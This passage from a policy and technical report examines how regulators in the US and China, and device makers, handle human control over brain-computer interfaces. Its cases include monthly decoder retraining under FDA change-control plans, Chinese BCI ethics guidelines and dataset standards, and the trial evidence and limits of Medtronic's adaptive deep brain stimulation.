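Suppose a company sells an implant like the one in Card and colleagues' trial. It wants to retrain each user's decoder once a month on the sentences she has confirmed as correct. When the FDA approved the device, it got 5% of words wrong in a standard test. Under the company's plan, a new version replaces the old one only if it

- gets no more than 6% of words wrong;
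- is no more than half a percentage point worse than the current version on the same sentences;
- makes no more errors than the current version on a list of urgent phrases, such as "I can't breathe";
- produces no words during ten minutes in which the user rests.

The company needs both of the first two tests. Without the 6% ceiling, it would only compare each version with the one before, so every update could be half a point worse and still pass. The error rate could then rise from 5% to 11% in twelve months.

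The tests also need enough data. With an error rate of 5% and a sample of 500 words, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or about one percentage point, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. With 20,000 words, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. They actually cluster, which increases the uncertainty, though testing both versions on the same sentences reduces it. A talkative user may produce 20,000 test words within a few months, but someone who uses the implant for a few requests a day may never do so. The company would need to set wider margins for her or ask her to copy sentences.

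Copied sentences would also help because the sentences the imagined user confirms may leave out the decoder's worst mistakes. The man in the speech trial left many imperfect sentences uncorrected. If she does the same, a test based only on her confirmed sentences will make the decoder look better than it is.

Rejecting a bad update can also be unsafe. The old decoder stays in place, but the brain signals keep drifting, so by the following month it may get 8% of words wrong. The plan should therefore include a response to repeated failure, such as a calibration session with a specialist. It should also let the user go back to the previous version if the new one passes every test but feels wrong to her.

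The company can't use this plan for everything it might like to change:

| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the network on the user's confirmed sentences | Yes, if the new version passes |
| Train it on recordings from all customers | No, the plan specifies her own data |
| Use the decoder to steer a wheelchair | No, this is a new use with new dangers |
| Add a language model that finishes her sentences | No, the plan covers only retraining the decoder |

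The last change would be tempting because it could make conversation much faster. But suppose she begins "I'd like some" and the software adds "tea" when she was going to say "time alone". She might accept "tea" because correcting the sentence takes effort. This wouldn't raise the word error rate, since she never attempted the rest of the sentence. The FDA could ask for a better test when it reviews a new submission, but the three-part plan doesn't direct reviewers to ask how much of a sentence should come from the user.

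### What changed in 2026

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers the whole life of a product, is still a draft, dated January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, it includes advice on transparency, bias and monitoring after release. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

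One binding rule did change on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's new quality-management regulation took effect. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for how device makers manage design and production. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the change should affect companies' paperwork more than anyone's control of an implant.

Generative AI may matter more. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework with two axes, how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants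 the FDA to refine it.

The sentence-finishing decoder shows why the second axis is awkward for communication devices. A wrong word in a lunch order is a nuisance, but the same mistake could be disastrous when the user is telling a surgeon whether to operate. The device's maker can't know in advance which conversations she will have. One solution would be to let her switch off the completions for important conversations, as long as the switch is easy to reach.

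The FDA is far from a settled policy on generative AI devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposed approach "competency-based", and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The same question could arise for brain implants if software began choosing a Parkinson's patient's treatment range as well as adjusting the current within it.

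The FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. That reasoning doesn't extend to a closed-loop implant, because no clinician can review an adjustment before it reaches the brain. Change control plans are also spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for authorities that want to adopt such plans.

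### Is human control more than a safety feature?

Under the FDA's approach, a company can measure how many patients find the fallback control within ten seconds, and a reviewer can reject the design if too few do. A charter's promise to respect autonomy is harder to check. The FDA's recommendation to prove that user intervention works isn't binding, but it is a better guide for an engineer than the wording of Article 14.

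Its weakness is that it treats human control as one of several ways to reduce risk. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard that the FDA recommends, designers should first try to make a device safe by design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. This is good engineering, but if tight limits on the current make the automatic mode safe enough, the maker has no safety reason to let the patient pause it. She might want to pause it anyway, perhaps because she doesn't feel like herself when the current keeps changing. Usability testing can't establish whether she is entitled to a control, because it tests only whether she can use one.

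The FDA also leaves it to the companies, the hospital and the courts to settle who should answer for a failure. Logs and component tests can show what failed, and a good log would help a court. The FDA could reasonably reply that Congress told it to judge whether devices are safe and effective, and that it has no special expertise in moral responsibility. Its BCI guidance does warn companies not to let trial participants overestimate their chance of benefit. The FDA also requires informed consent in trials, but that consent doesn't determine who controls the implant three years later.

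The FDA's own methods could close some of the gap. The agency already accepts questionnaires as evidence when patients are the best judges of an outcome, as with pain. A company could show users a sample of the sentences their decoder produced last week and ask whether each one expressed what they had meant, then require every new decoder to score at least as well as the old one. For stimulators, it could ask patients whether they feel able to refuse or change the treatment. Researchers would first have to validate such questions for the people who will answer them. Even then, a manic patient who was delighted with his implant would probably give it the highest score, so his family's answers would have to count too.

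## China's ethics guidelines and technical standards for brain-computer interfaces

China's research ethics guidelines address the autonomy of participants in BCI studies, while its technical standards for medical devices mostly cover vocabulary, tests and data. The newest standard, published in September 2026, sets quality requirements for the electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings that companies use to train AI decoders. Better recordings should reduce mistakes, but they don't give patients or doctors a way to stop a device when it makes one.

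### What researchers owe their participants

*Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) is a non-binding document that China's science ministry issued in February 2024 for researchers' reference. A subcommittee on AI ethics wrote it for the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. It covers both implants and headsets, and its reference list includes the FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs.

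Under the definition in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *脑机接口研究伦理指引* (2024), a BCI makes an external device behave in line with the person's will. This is the document's closest phrase to meaningful human control, and it resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. The English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) omits the phrase, mentioning commands to the device but not the person's will. However, the definition creates no duty, and read literally, it would exclude a speech decoder whenever the decoder produced the wrong word.

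Researchers must obtain written consent, and must obtain it again if they discover new risks. Participants may withdraw unconditionally at any stage. A later passage adds a right to stop at any time, and the Chinese verb changes from *tuichu* (to leave) to *zhongzhi* (to break off or suspend). CSET translates both as "withdraw". The difference could matter to someone whose robotic arm is moving towards her face, because leaving the study won't stop the arm. The Chinese wording could be read as giving her a right to stop the movement, but it doesn't require anyone to build the control she would need.

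Research teams should also have ways to correct common operating errors, an emergency plan and a procedure for suspending the work. The guidelines call for systems to become more controllable but don't specify who should be able to control them or how fast. They come closer to meeting the tracing condition, since they call for accountability from design through use and a clear division of responsibility among the provider, the researchers and the participants. Participants testing an unproven decoder should presumably bear very little of that responsibility.

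Under the guidelines, doctors decide after the study whether to remove an implant, depending on the patient's condition. This provision doesn't mention the patient's wishes, although the guidelines' general principle of respecting participants' decisions would still apply.

### Enhancement and ethics review

The guidelines favour BCIs that restore lost functions. Researchers may explore devices that adjust healthy people's attention, sleep or memory, but only under strict regulation and with a clear benefit. They should tightly control research that could cause addiction or affect normal thinking, and avoid research that markedly blurs a person's autonomy or sense of self.

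Under the guidelines, enhancement devices should also not replace or weaken human judgement until the technology has proved better than people and society has reached a consensus. The wearer's agreement is not a condition. Even if a headset proves better than its wearer at deciding when she should stop working, and most people approve of such headsets, she may still want to decide for herself. The general rules on consent would protect her in a study, but the clause on judgement seems to treat handing over decisions mainly as a question of performance and public opinion.

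Ethics review gives the guidelines some indirect force. The science ministry's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) makes review compulsory for research with human participants. It also requires institutions to set up a review committee if their work in medicine, the life sciences or AI involves ethically sensitive areas. The BCI guidelines require researchers to explain the risks and how they will prevent them. A committee could therefore refuse to approve a study until the team had shown how a participant would halt the device, even though neither text explicitly requires a stop button.

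### Three standards for medical devices

A company that wants to sell a BCI as a medical device needs approval from the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), China's counterpart to the FDA. *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026) reports that the regulator defines a BCI device as equipment that measures signals from the central nervous system and decodes them in real time, allowing interaction or closed-loop feedback between the patient and an external device. The NMPA has published three industry standards in this field.

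| Subject | Published | What it could contribute to control |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 16 September 2025 | Companies and reviewers use words in the same sense |
| Tests of sensing and response in implanted closed-loop stimulators | 28 September 2025 | Evidence that an implant detects a signal and responds as designed |
| Quality of EEG datasets for AI algorithms | 14 September 2026 | Fewer decoding errors |

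Of the three standards, the one for stimulators relates most directly to the patient's treatment. But testing to that standard, like the performance measures in IEC 60601-1-10, can't show whether the implant's rule suits the patient or whether she can pause it.

The dataset standard, YY/T 2029—2026, takes effect on 1 September 2027. The regulator's notice, which Xinhua reproduced as *全球首个人工智能+脑机接口标准中国首发* (2026), gives little more than the standard's number, title, scope and start date. According to Luo Nan's *我国首项脑机接口与人工智能医疗器械融合标准发布* (2026), the standard covers datasets for the development, production and quality control of BCI devices in which AI processes the EEG signal after recording. It doesn't cover what a user or clinician can do while the device is running.

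Officials have described the requirements in general terms. According to a television report republished by the Shanghai Free-Trade Zone, *全球首个人工智能+脑机接口标准中国首发，将于2027年9月1日起正式实施* (2026), the standard sets technical requirements and test methods for collecting, processing, annotating, storing and accessing data. It specifies how to place electrodes, how often to sample the signal and how to record it. On storage and access, officials emphasise that hospitals should be able to trace recordings to their source and share them. Li Shu, one of the drafters, said the core quality requirements are rigid but companies have some freedom over technical methods.

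Li compared existing datasets to files in different dialects. Some teams record from 64 channels and others from 128, and their labels differ. Li also said some sample the signal twice a second and others 1,000 times. The lower figure is probably a mistake, although People's Daily Online's *这一领域，中国为全球定义标准！* (2026) repeats it. A recorder needs more than two samples per cycle to capture a rhythm, so beta activity at 30 cycles a second needs more than 60 samples a second. Sampling twice a second would miss nearly everything of interest in an EEG.

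Annotation is harder to standardise than sampling, because the label for a piece of EEG is often a guess about what someone intended. A researcher might ask a participant to imagine closing her hand, then label the next four seconds "close". If her mind wandered, the label is wrong, even if the electrodes were placed carefully. A draft inspection guide from Beijing's drug regulator, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南（征求意见稿）*, shows how makers of AI medical devices might check labels: one person annotates, another reviews and a third settles disagreements. This works well for an X-ray, which all three can examine, but none of them can observe what a participant intended. As with the man in the speech study, she may be the only person who knows, so a good annotation procedure would ask her.

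### Pooling the recordings

Common rules would also make it easier to combine data from many hospitals. In October 2026, *全国首个国家脑机接口高质量数据集建设项目在武汉启动* (Li and Chang, 2026) reported the launch of a national BCI dataset, led by Tongji Hospital in Wuhan and due for completion in 2027. It will cover ten areas of medicine, including Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, stroke and speech disorders. Li and Chang explain that a general-purpose EEG model needs over ten thousand hours of clinical recordings across several hospitals and diseases, whereas public datasets are small and come mostly from laboratories.

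The European Group on Ethics worries about this kind of infrastructure. But it might benefit a patient with an unusual brain injury, because a small dataset is unlikely to include anyone with a similar injury.

A shared data format would let a patient's new hospital read recordings from the old one, but brain signals would still drift, so the decoder might still need recalibrating. Luo Minmin, who heads the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, therefore overstated the benefits when telling CCTV News in *脑机接口再迎新标准 将如何影响你我生活？* (2026) that patients who change hospitals will be able to take their device's training data with them and won't need to adapt to the device again.

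It is also unclear whether the standard applies to a decoder that keeps learning at home. The standard covers development, production and quality control. A user's everyday corrections do not clearly fall under any of these, unless the regulator treats each retraining as further development. In that case, a family would have to place a headset's electrodes with near-laboratory precision.

### How a recommended standard becomes binding

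The "T" in YY/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Yet Yuan Peng, a deputy head of device registration at the NMPA, said the standard makes data quality a requirement for entering the market, and Luo Minmin said products with substandard data won't be sold. The approval process explains why they describe a recommended standard as if it were mandatory.

A company applying to register a device submits technical requirements that set out what the device must do and how to test it. Once the NMPA registers the device, these requirements bind the company. In its inspection notice (2026), the NMPA instructs laboratories to test devices against mandatory standards and the registered requirements. A recommended standard can therefore become binding for a particular device if the company's requirements refer to it.

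This route suits the stimulator standard, because a laboratory can feed an implant an artificial brain signal and measure the response. It suits the dataset standard less well, because a laboratory can't examine training data by testing the finished device. The dataset standard will probably have most of its effect earlier, when reviewers ask a company to justify its data. The company can show that it followed the standard or, as with FDA guidance, offer a convincing alternative. Luo's statement may therefore prove accurate in practice, though it overstates the law.

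The same route could make a stop control enforceable. If a company registers a requirement that its robotic arm halt within half a second of the user's signal, a laboratory can test the arm against it. An inspector has nothing to test a stop control against unless the registered requirements or a mandatory standard covers it.

### The international committee

The corresponding international body is SC 43, a BCI subcommittee that the standards organisations ISO and IEC set up in 2022 under their joint committee on information technology. China provides its secretariat and chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *SC 43 Business Plan 2025* (2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 11 participating countries, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan.

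SC 43 can't write the missing rule for an adaptive stimulator because its scope excludes human implants and medical applications. By spring 2026 it had published a vocabulary, a collection of use cases and a data format. The data format, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), covers the structure, description and annotation of recordings from EEG and other non-surgical methods. It overlaps in subject with the Chinese dataset standard. Chen (2026), in *全球首个人工智能+脑机接口标准发布*, reports that a Tianjin University laboratory was a core drafter of the Chinese standard and that several of its researchers serve as experts in SC 43's working groups.

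Some of SC 43's unfinished projects are more relevant to control. One covers how to evaluate BCIs' usability and another gives an overview of ethical concerns, but both will be technical reports, which inform readers without setting requirements. A planned specification on testing and monitoring non-medical BCIs could go further, for instance by including a test of whether a gamer can suspend a headset's commands without taking it off. Such a test would be useful for home headsets that the EU's oversight duties may not cover.

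The line between medical and non-medical BCIs may also change. SC 43 has a group working on its scope, and one of its proposals concerns BCIs for disorders of consciousness, a use that is hard to call non-medical.

### What better data can do for a user

A device already approved in China helps to test how far data quality goes. The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* describes an implant from the Shanghai company Borui Kang for people whose arms and legs are paralysed by a spinal injury in the neck. It reads brain signals and moves a glove so that the wearer can grasp things. (The EEG standard may not apply to it. Chen describes that standard as supporting datasets for non-invasive BCIs, whereas this device records from inside the skull.)

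Suppose the decoder in a glove like this one makes 500 decisions a day while the user wants her hand to stay open. If it wrongly closes the glove 4% of the time, she has 20 unwanted grasps a day. If the company retrains the decoder on better data and the error rate falls to 1%, she has 5, which is a real improvement, especially if she is holding someone's hand.

How she can respond to the remaining five depends on the design. Suppose she opens the glove by imagining an open hand, and the decoder recognises this at the first attempt 90% of the time before the retraining and 98% afterwards. Grasps that she can't immediately release then fall from 20 × 0.10 = 2 a day to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. So the inference from data quality to control is partly right, because better data also improves the override when the override passes through the decoder.

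The calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, and they probably aren't. A loose connection or a burst of electrical noise that closes the glove by mistake may also hide her attempt to open it. She needs a way to open the glove that doesn't rely on the same signal, such as a spoken command or a switch she can press with her chin. If the company provides neither that nor a decoded release command, even perfectly annotated training data won't help her during any of the five grasps.

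Standards still in preparation could address this. Officials say the NMPA is working on ten national and three industry standards, including on signal decoding, key performance tests and reliability. They haven't named user override as a subject, but a performance standard could easily include a test of how long the glove takes to let go after the user signals it to stop, with the brain signal deliberately disrupted.

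## Adaptive deep brain stimulation

The device maker Medtronic brought the first adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease to market. Medtronic (2025) announced European and British approval on 13 January 2025, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) dates the American approval to 20 February.

The adaptive mode runs on Medtronic's Percept implants, so people who already had one could start using it without more surgery. In its US announcement, Medtronic (2025) said more than 40,000 people had these implants and called the release the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. But that figure includes everyone with a Percept, whether or not they use the adaptive mode, and patients don't use their brain signals to operate anything.

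### The signal, the thresholds and the limits

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes an implant that measures the voltage around its electrodes 250 times a second and calculates the strength of one narrow band of brain rhythms. A clinician chooses the band, usually around the tallest peak between 8 and 30 cycles a second, which is most often in the beta range. The implant then compares that strength with one or two thresholds.

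| | Single-threshold mode | Dual-threshold mode |
|---|---|---|
| Signal above the (upper) threshold | Current rises to its upper limit in 250 milliseconds | Current climbs slowly, by default over 2.5 minutes |
| Signal between two thresholds | Does not arise | Current stays where it is |
| Signal below the (lower) threshold | Current falls to its lower limit in 250 milliseconds | Current falls slowly, by default over 5 minutes |
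| How long the signal must last first | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 1.2 to 2 seconds |
| What the mode is meant to follow | Long bursts of beta activity | Medication taking effect and wearing off |

Clinicians set the upper limit on the current while the patient is off her medication, choosing the highest safe level that controls her symptoms with few side effects. They set the lower limit while she is on medication, choosing the lowest level that still works. For the dual mode, they then hold the current at its lower limit and measure the signal for 30 seconds to get the upper threshold. They get the lower threshold by measuring the signal with the current at its upper limit.

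Suppose the limits are 1.7 and 2.3 milliamps (mA). *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) reports average limits close to these for patients in Berlin. At 11 a.m. the patient's tablet wears off, and her beta activity rises above the upper threshold and stays there. The current starts to climb and reaches 2.3 mA about two and a half minutes later. Once her next tablet takes effect, her beta activity drops below the lower threshold and the current comes down.

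Clinicians can change the band, the thresholds, the limits and, in the dual mode, how fast the current changes. Patients in Medtronic's trial could change much less, but they could pause the adaptive mode at any time, which returned the implant to their earlier fixed settings. They could also trigger a 30-second recording of their brain activity when a symptom appeared, to show the clinician later.

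*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, reports that current adaptive systems typically use one threshold or two. Medtronic's system follows a fixed rule and has no trained model in the loop, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover it.

### Why nobody can approve each change

A controller that updates the current four times a second would make 345,600 updates a day, or about 31 million in the 90 days between two clinic visits. A neurologist who spent one second approving each update would need 360 days without sleep to approve them all. If the patient had to approve them instead, she would face four requests a second, even while she slept.

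Nobody approves each pulse in conventional stimulation either. At 125 pulses a second, a standard rate, a stimulator delivers 10.8 million pulses a day. The clinician approves their strength. With adaptive stimulation, the clinician approves a range of strengths and a rule for moving within it. Medtronic describes this as automating treatment "within clinician-defined parameters".

The limits are therefore the main safeguard, since no update can push the current below 1.7 or above 2.3 mA. Within that range, the harm an error can do depends on how fast the controller changes the current. If the current needs 150 seconds to climb 0.6 mA, one wrong update raises it by 0.001 mA, which is too little to feel. Crossing the whole range takes 600 wrong updates in a row, so a patient who starts to feel worse has time to pause the adaptive mode. In a fast controller like the single-threshold mode, a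 few wrong updates could swing the current from one limit to the other in under a second. Pausing can still end a repeated fault, but the clinician has to choose limits that make any single swing tolerable.

Review between visits is crude. The implant in Medtronic's trial stored its signal as ten-minute averages for up to 60 days. At four updates a second, each average would cover 2,400 updates, and by a 90-day visit the first month would be missing. A clinic that relied on such a record would have to collect it at least every 60 days. Even then, a clinician might see from the record that the current stayed high all afternoon, but not why.

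### The trial behind the approval

The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial in the United States, Canada and Europe that enrolled 68 people between December 2020 and July 2022, all already stable on conventional stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 40 people were able to test the dual-threshold mode for 30 days and 35 the single-threshold mode. Those who tolerated both tried them in random order without knowing which mode was on.

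The trial's main measure was the time each day when symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements, which patients recorded in a diary. The goal was for at least half of the participants to keep roughly as much of this good time as they had before. The researchers added a cut-off after the fact, counting participants as successes if they lost less than two hours of good time a day. By that standard, 91% succeeded in the dual mode and 79% in the single mode. Because participants could lose almost two hours a day and still count as successes, these percentages are evidence that the adaptive mode is tolerable, not that it is better.

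Helen Bronte-Stewart, who led the trial, reported in a conference abstract that good time rose by an average of 1.4 hours a day in the dual mode and 0.6 hours in the single mode. But Koeglsperger and colleagues count 13 participants who did worse in the dual mode than on conventional stimulation, against 22 who did better. In the single mode, 16 did worse and 13 did better. Quality-of-life scores didn't change.

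All but one of the side effects caused by stimulation cleared up while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and the device caused no serious harm during about ten months of follow-up. Koeglsperger and colleagues are cautious about these results. About a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate the adaptive mode or their signal was too poor. Participants also knew when they had moved from conventional to adaptive stimulation, so their hopes may have influenced their diary entries. Bronte-Stewart's figure of 44 out of 45 people choosing to continue is less impressive because most of those who got on badly with the adaptive mode had already left.

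### A controller that follows the wrong thing

At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Busch and colleagues set up the commercial version for eight patients. Each patient needed 4 to 13 programming visits. One gave up because the visits were too burdensome for the expected benefit, and another later went back to fixed settings because of trouble walking. The other six stayed on the adaptive mode. Average well-being improved from 5.9 to 6.7 points, though the patients knew which mode they were using.

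In the early weeks, patients often had too little stimulation during the day, long spells of stiffness in the morning, painful muscle contractions at night, slurred speech or more involuntary movement. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres, so the device was not adapting the stimulation there.

Vigorous movement can create electrical noise that the implant mistakes for beta activity. A patient with involuntary movements may therefore get more current, which can cause more movement and so more noise. The controller follows its rule throughout, but it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for meaningful human control, much as the image classifier that relied on snow did, because the current responds to movement when the reason to raise it is stiffness.

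The Berlin team found the problem in one patient by watching the signal live while the patient walked in the clinic. They switched to the side of the brain with less noise, lowered the upper limit and made the implant wait 3.6 seconds before reacting. They also found patients' own recordings useful for spotting such episodes, since only the patients knew what they were doing at the time.

### Machine learning in research systems

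Researchers are now trying to improve walking, which conventional stimulation often treats poorly and can make worse. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarise a study from Bronte-Stewart's laboratory in which a simple threshold based on the length of beta bursts improved freezing (the sudden inability to step forward) and did about as well as continuous stimulation. Two studies from June 2026 used machine learning.

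*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, 2026) reports work at the University of California, San Francisco, in which the stimulation current changed within each step. A small classifier inside the implant estimated from brain signals whether the opposite leg was swinging forward. If it was, the current rose from half the patient's usual level to the full level, then dropped again. The team found a usable signal in all five participants, but its location or frequency differed from person to person.

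Three of them then tried the new mode at home in a double-blind comparison, for 8 to 10 days per setting. They reported fewer falls than with continuous stimulation, but the estimate is very uncertain (odds ratio 4.35, 95% CI 1.07 to 20.22). One of the three never fell under any setting, so the result depends on two people. Stiffness ratings worsened across the group, and one participant froze more often. The researchers recorded no adverse events, which suggests that this measure can miss cases where one symptom improves while another worsens. Patients might accept that trade-off, but someone should ask them whether they do.

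Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), a team in Lausanne, kept most of their machine learning outside the implant. In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, they trained decoders to tell from brain activity whether a person was sitting, standing or walking. Decoders trained on untreated patients scored 66.5% on a measure combining missed and false detections. When the same patients took their medication and switched on their stimulators, the score fell to 38.2%, not far above chance for three activities. Treatment had changed the brain signal that was supposed to guide stimulation, so the team had to train separate decoders for each state of treatment.

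The implant couldn't run all of these, so the researchers used them to choose the best frequency band for each patient, and the implant applied an ordinary threshold to that band. Four people tried this system. Their walking improved without reported side effects, but they used it outside the laboratory for only 17 to 41 minutes each. This approach helps oversight because, although a learned model helps to design the rule, the rule the implant runs is simple enough for a neurologist to read.

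### What happens when stimulation stops

When stimulation stops, tremor can return within minutes, and stiffness and slowness follow over minutes to hours. Patients can usually manage a short, supervised break, and the ADAPT-PD clinicians switched stimulation off for 15 minutes to measure each patient's signal. But if stimulation stops suddenly at home, a patient may be unable to walk to the phone or hold the controller that would turn the implant back on.

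In rare cases, people whose stimulation stopped abruptly after years of treatment, because a battery ran out or surgeons had to remove an infected implant, have developed extreme rigidity, fever and confusion. This can be fatal, and extra medication doesn't always help, so doctors try to restore the stimulation quickly.

An adaptive controller can also cause a patient to lose treatment by turning the current down automatically. Earlier experimental systems could reduce the current to zero, and Stanslaski and colleagues note that symptoms sometimes returned. ADAPT-PD therefore set a minimum current for each patient that still controlled their symptoms.

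The adaptive mode may not make the battery last much longer, either. It cut the energy delivered to the brain by only about 11% to 15% in the trial, and Koeglsperger and colleagues estimate that sensing can increase an implant's power use by up to 15%.

### Is there still a human in the loop?

In 2020, Stephen Rainey and Yasemin Erden argued in *Correcting the Brain?* that closed-loop devices leave no "human in the loop". They compared an ordinary decision to going for a drive, where the driver can turn back if she changes her mind. In a closed loop, they wrote, software keeps enforcing a choice that somebody made when calibrating the device. They exempted stimulation for Parkinson's disease because its users could often adjust it or switch it off. The adaptive version had not yet reached the market.

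Their objection applies only in part to the new devices. A patient can pause the adaptive mode, and beta activity is a guide to movement, whereas Rainey and Erden were mostly worried about devices that maintain a chosen mental state. But a patient will only do so if she notices something wrong. Until then, the device uses thresholds that a clinician chose weeks earlier. Rainey later wrote that the user of a closed loop "undergoes" its activity, which seems a fair description of that period.

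Defenders of adaptive stimulation can reply that Parkinson's disease already takes away a great deal of control. A woman who can't predict whether she will be able to button her coat at four o'clock gains agency if the device makes her symptoms more predictable, even though she has no say in each change of current. Some evidence supports this. In ADAPT-PD, 66% of the people who stayed on the adaptive mode reported smaller swings in their symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues also report that about 45% of patients preferred the adaptive mode although their diaries showed less time with good symptom control, and suggest that a greater sense of confidence or control may be one reason. This explanation is a guess, because the trial recorded which mode patients preferred but didn't measure their sense of control.

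Patients can want control over their device as well as over their day. After three months on the commercial adaptive mode, one man in the Lausanne study was satisfied overall and said he slept and moved better. But Scafa and colleagues report that his legs felt heavy when he walked, so he kept overriding the adaptive mode and turning up the current by hand. He knew when he was about to go for a walk, but the controller followed slow changes in beta activity and could not detect his plans. His treatment would have been worse if the manufacturer had removed the manual control on the grounds that automation made it unnecessary.

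### Judging a treatment that acts on the judge

Another possible explanation for why people with less good time preferred the adaptive mode is that stimulation, which can affect mood and thinking, changed how they rated their treatment. Nothing in the ADAPT-PD results shows that this happened, but the trial wasn't designed to find out. Its planned measures covered movement, speech, sleep, quality of life and satisfaction, and a patient whose standards had shifted could score well on many of these. Keeping patients unaware of which adaptive mode they were using helps guard against wishful thinking, but it can't correct for a real effect of stimulation on judgement.

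An adaptive controller would not have detected the mania in the patient Müller and Rotter describe. It would have kept adjusting the current for his stiffness in response to beta activity, whose links with mood Koeglsperger and colleagues describe as limited and inconsistent.

Automatic adjustment also makes it harder to know which of a patient's opinions to trust. With fixed settings, a neurologist can ask her what she thinks with the stimulator on and again with it off. In adaptive mode, she might answer at 1.7 mA in the morning and at 2.3 mA in the late afternoon, and her medication will have changed as well. If her answers differ, neither is obviously the authentic one.

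It would help if the clinic asked her the same questions at both limits and again after a few weeks on fixed settings, and also asked someone who lives with her. Long interviews would be better than a preference questionnaire, because a patient can be pleased with her treatment and still say that she doesn't feel like herself. Before switching on the adaptive mode, she and her neurologist could also agree which changes, such as reckless spending or sleeping three hours a night, would send her back to fixed settings. This raises Rainey and Erden's worry again, because her earlier self would be binding her later one. The constraint is fairly mild, though, because the clinic can switch the adaptive mode on again.

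### Explanations a neurologist can use

If control depends on limits and review, clinicians need to understand what the device has been doing. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that most methods for explaining AI don't help them do so. They cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any such method. Their proposal draws on interviews with clinicians that Schopp and two colleagues published in 2025. They report that most clinicians wanted to know how particular brain signals relate to symptoms and what a change of settings would probably do to the patient, rather than have a full account of the algorithm.

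On this view, an explanation is clinically meaningful if clinicians or patients can interpret it, act on it and use it in medical reasoning. If software recommends a higher upper limit on a patient's stimulation current, for example, her neurologist would be helped more by seeing that her beta activity rises every afternoon, that her current has been at its limit for two hours a day, and that similar patients improved with 0.2 mA more but sometimes slurred their speech than by seeing a chart of the network's internal weights, which would be useless to most neurologists.

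The Berlin cases fit this account well, even though the device used no machine learning. The doctors knew the rule it followed, but they needed to know whether the beta activity was real. An explanation such as "signal above threshold, current increased" would have been accurate but misleading. A good display would flag the probable noise and show what the patient was doing at the time.

NeuroXplain, a design by Schopp and colleagues, would add a dashboard to a Medtronic research implant. The dashboard would show timestamped brain signals, the patient's activity, the current settings, and the expected benefits and side effects of each recommendation. Clinicians would approve recommendations at routine appointments, which is a realistic pace for human approval, and the system would log every override. The dashboard exists only as a mock-up with invented data, and nobody has tested whether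 it leads to better decisions.

Two features of the design need more work. The system would automatically label a case "matched" when the clinician's decision agrees with the AI's recommendation, and it could later learn from such feedback. If a busy neurologist accepted a recommendation without thinking, the software would then be trained as if the recommendation were right. Asking clinicians to enter their own choice before they see the recommendation would largely prevent this.

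The other weakness is how little patients would get. Schopp and colleagues say patients need explanations more than clinicians do, because an opaque system can undermine their autonomy and consent. Yet patients would get only a plain-language treatment status and an off switch. Depending on their condition, they might have no part in decisions about how the stimulation works. ADAPT-PD's participants already had a gentler option, the pause control. A patient's screen could include that control and a short reason for the latest change, such as "More stimulation since 3 p.m. because your signal suggests stiffness. Does that match how you feel?" The patient's answer would give the neurologist information that the brain signal can't provide.

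## Speech and movement interfaces with AI assistance

Speech and movement interfaces turn a user's brain signals into words and movements, and AI increasingly shapes the output. In a speech interface, a language model fills in what the signals leave unclear. In a robotic arm, an AI assistant estimates what the user is reaching for and helps steer the arm towards it. This help usually improves the result, but it can also override correct signals from the user.

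### Choosing between "no" and "now"

A speech decoder multiplies two estimates for each candidate word. A neural network estimates how well the brain activity fits the word, and a language model estimates how likely the word is, given the other words.

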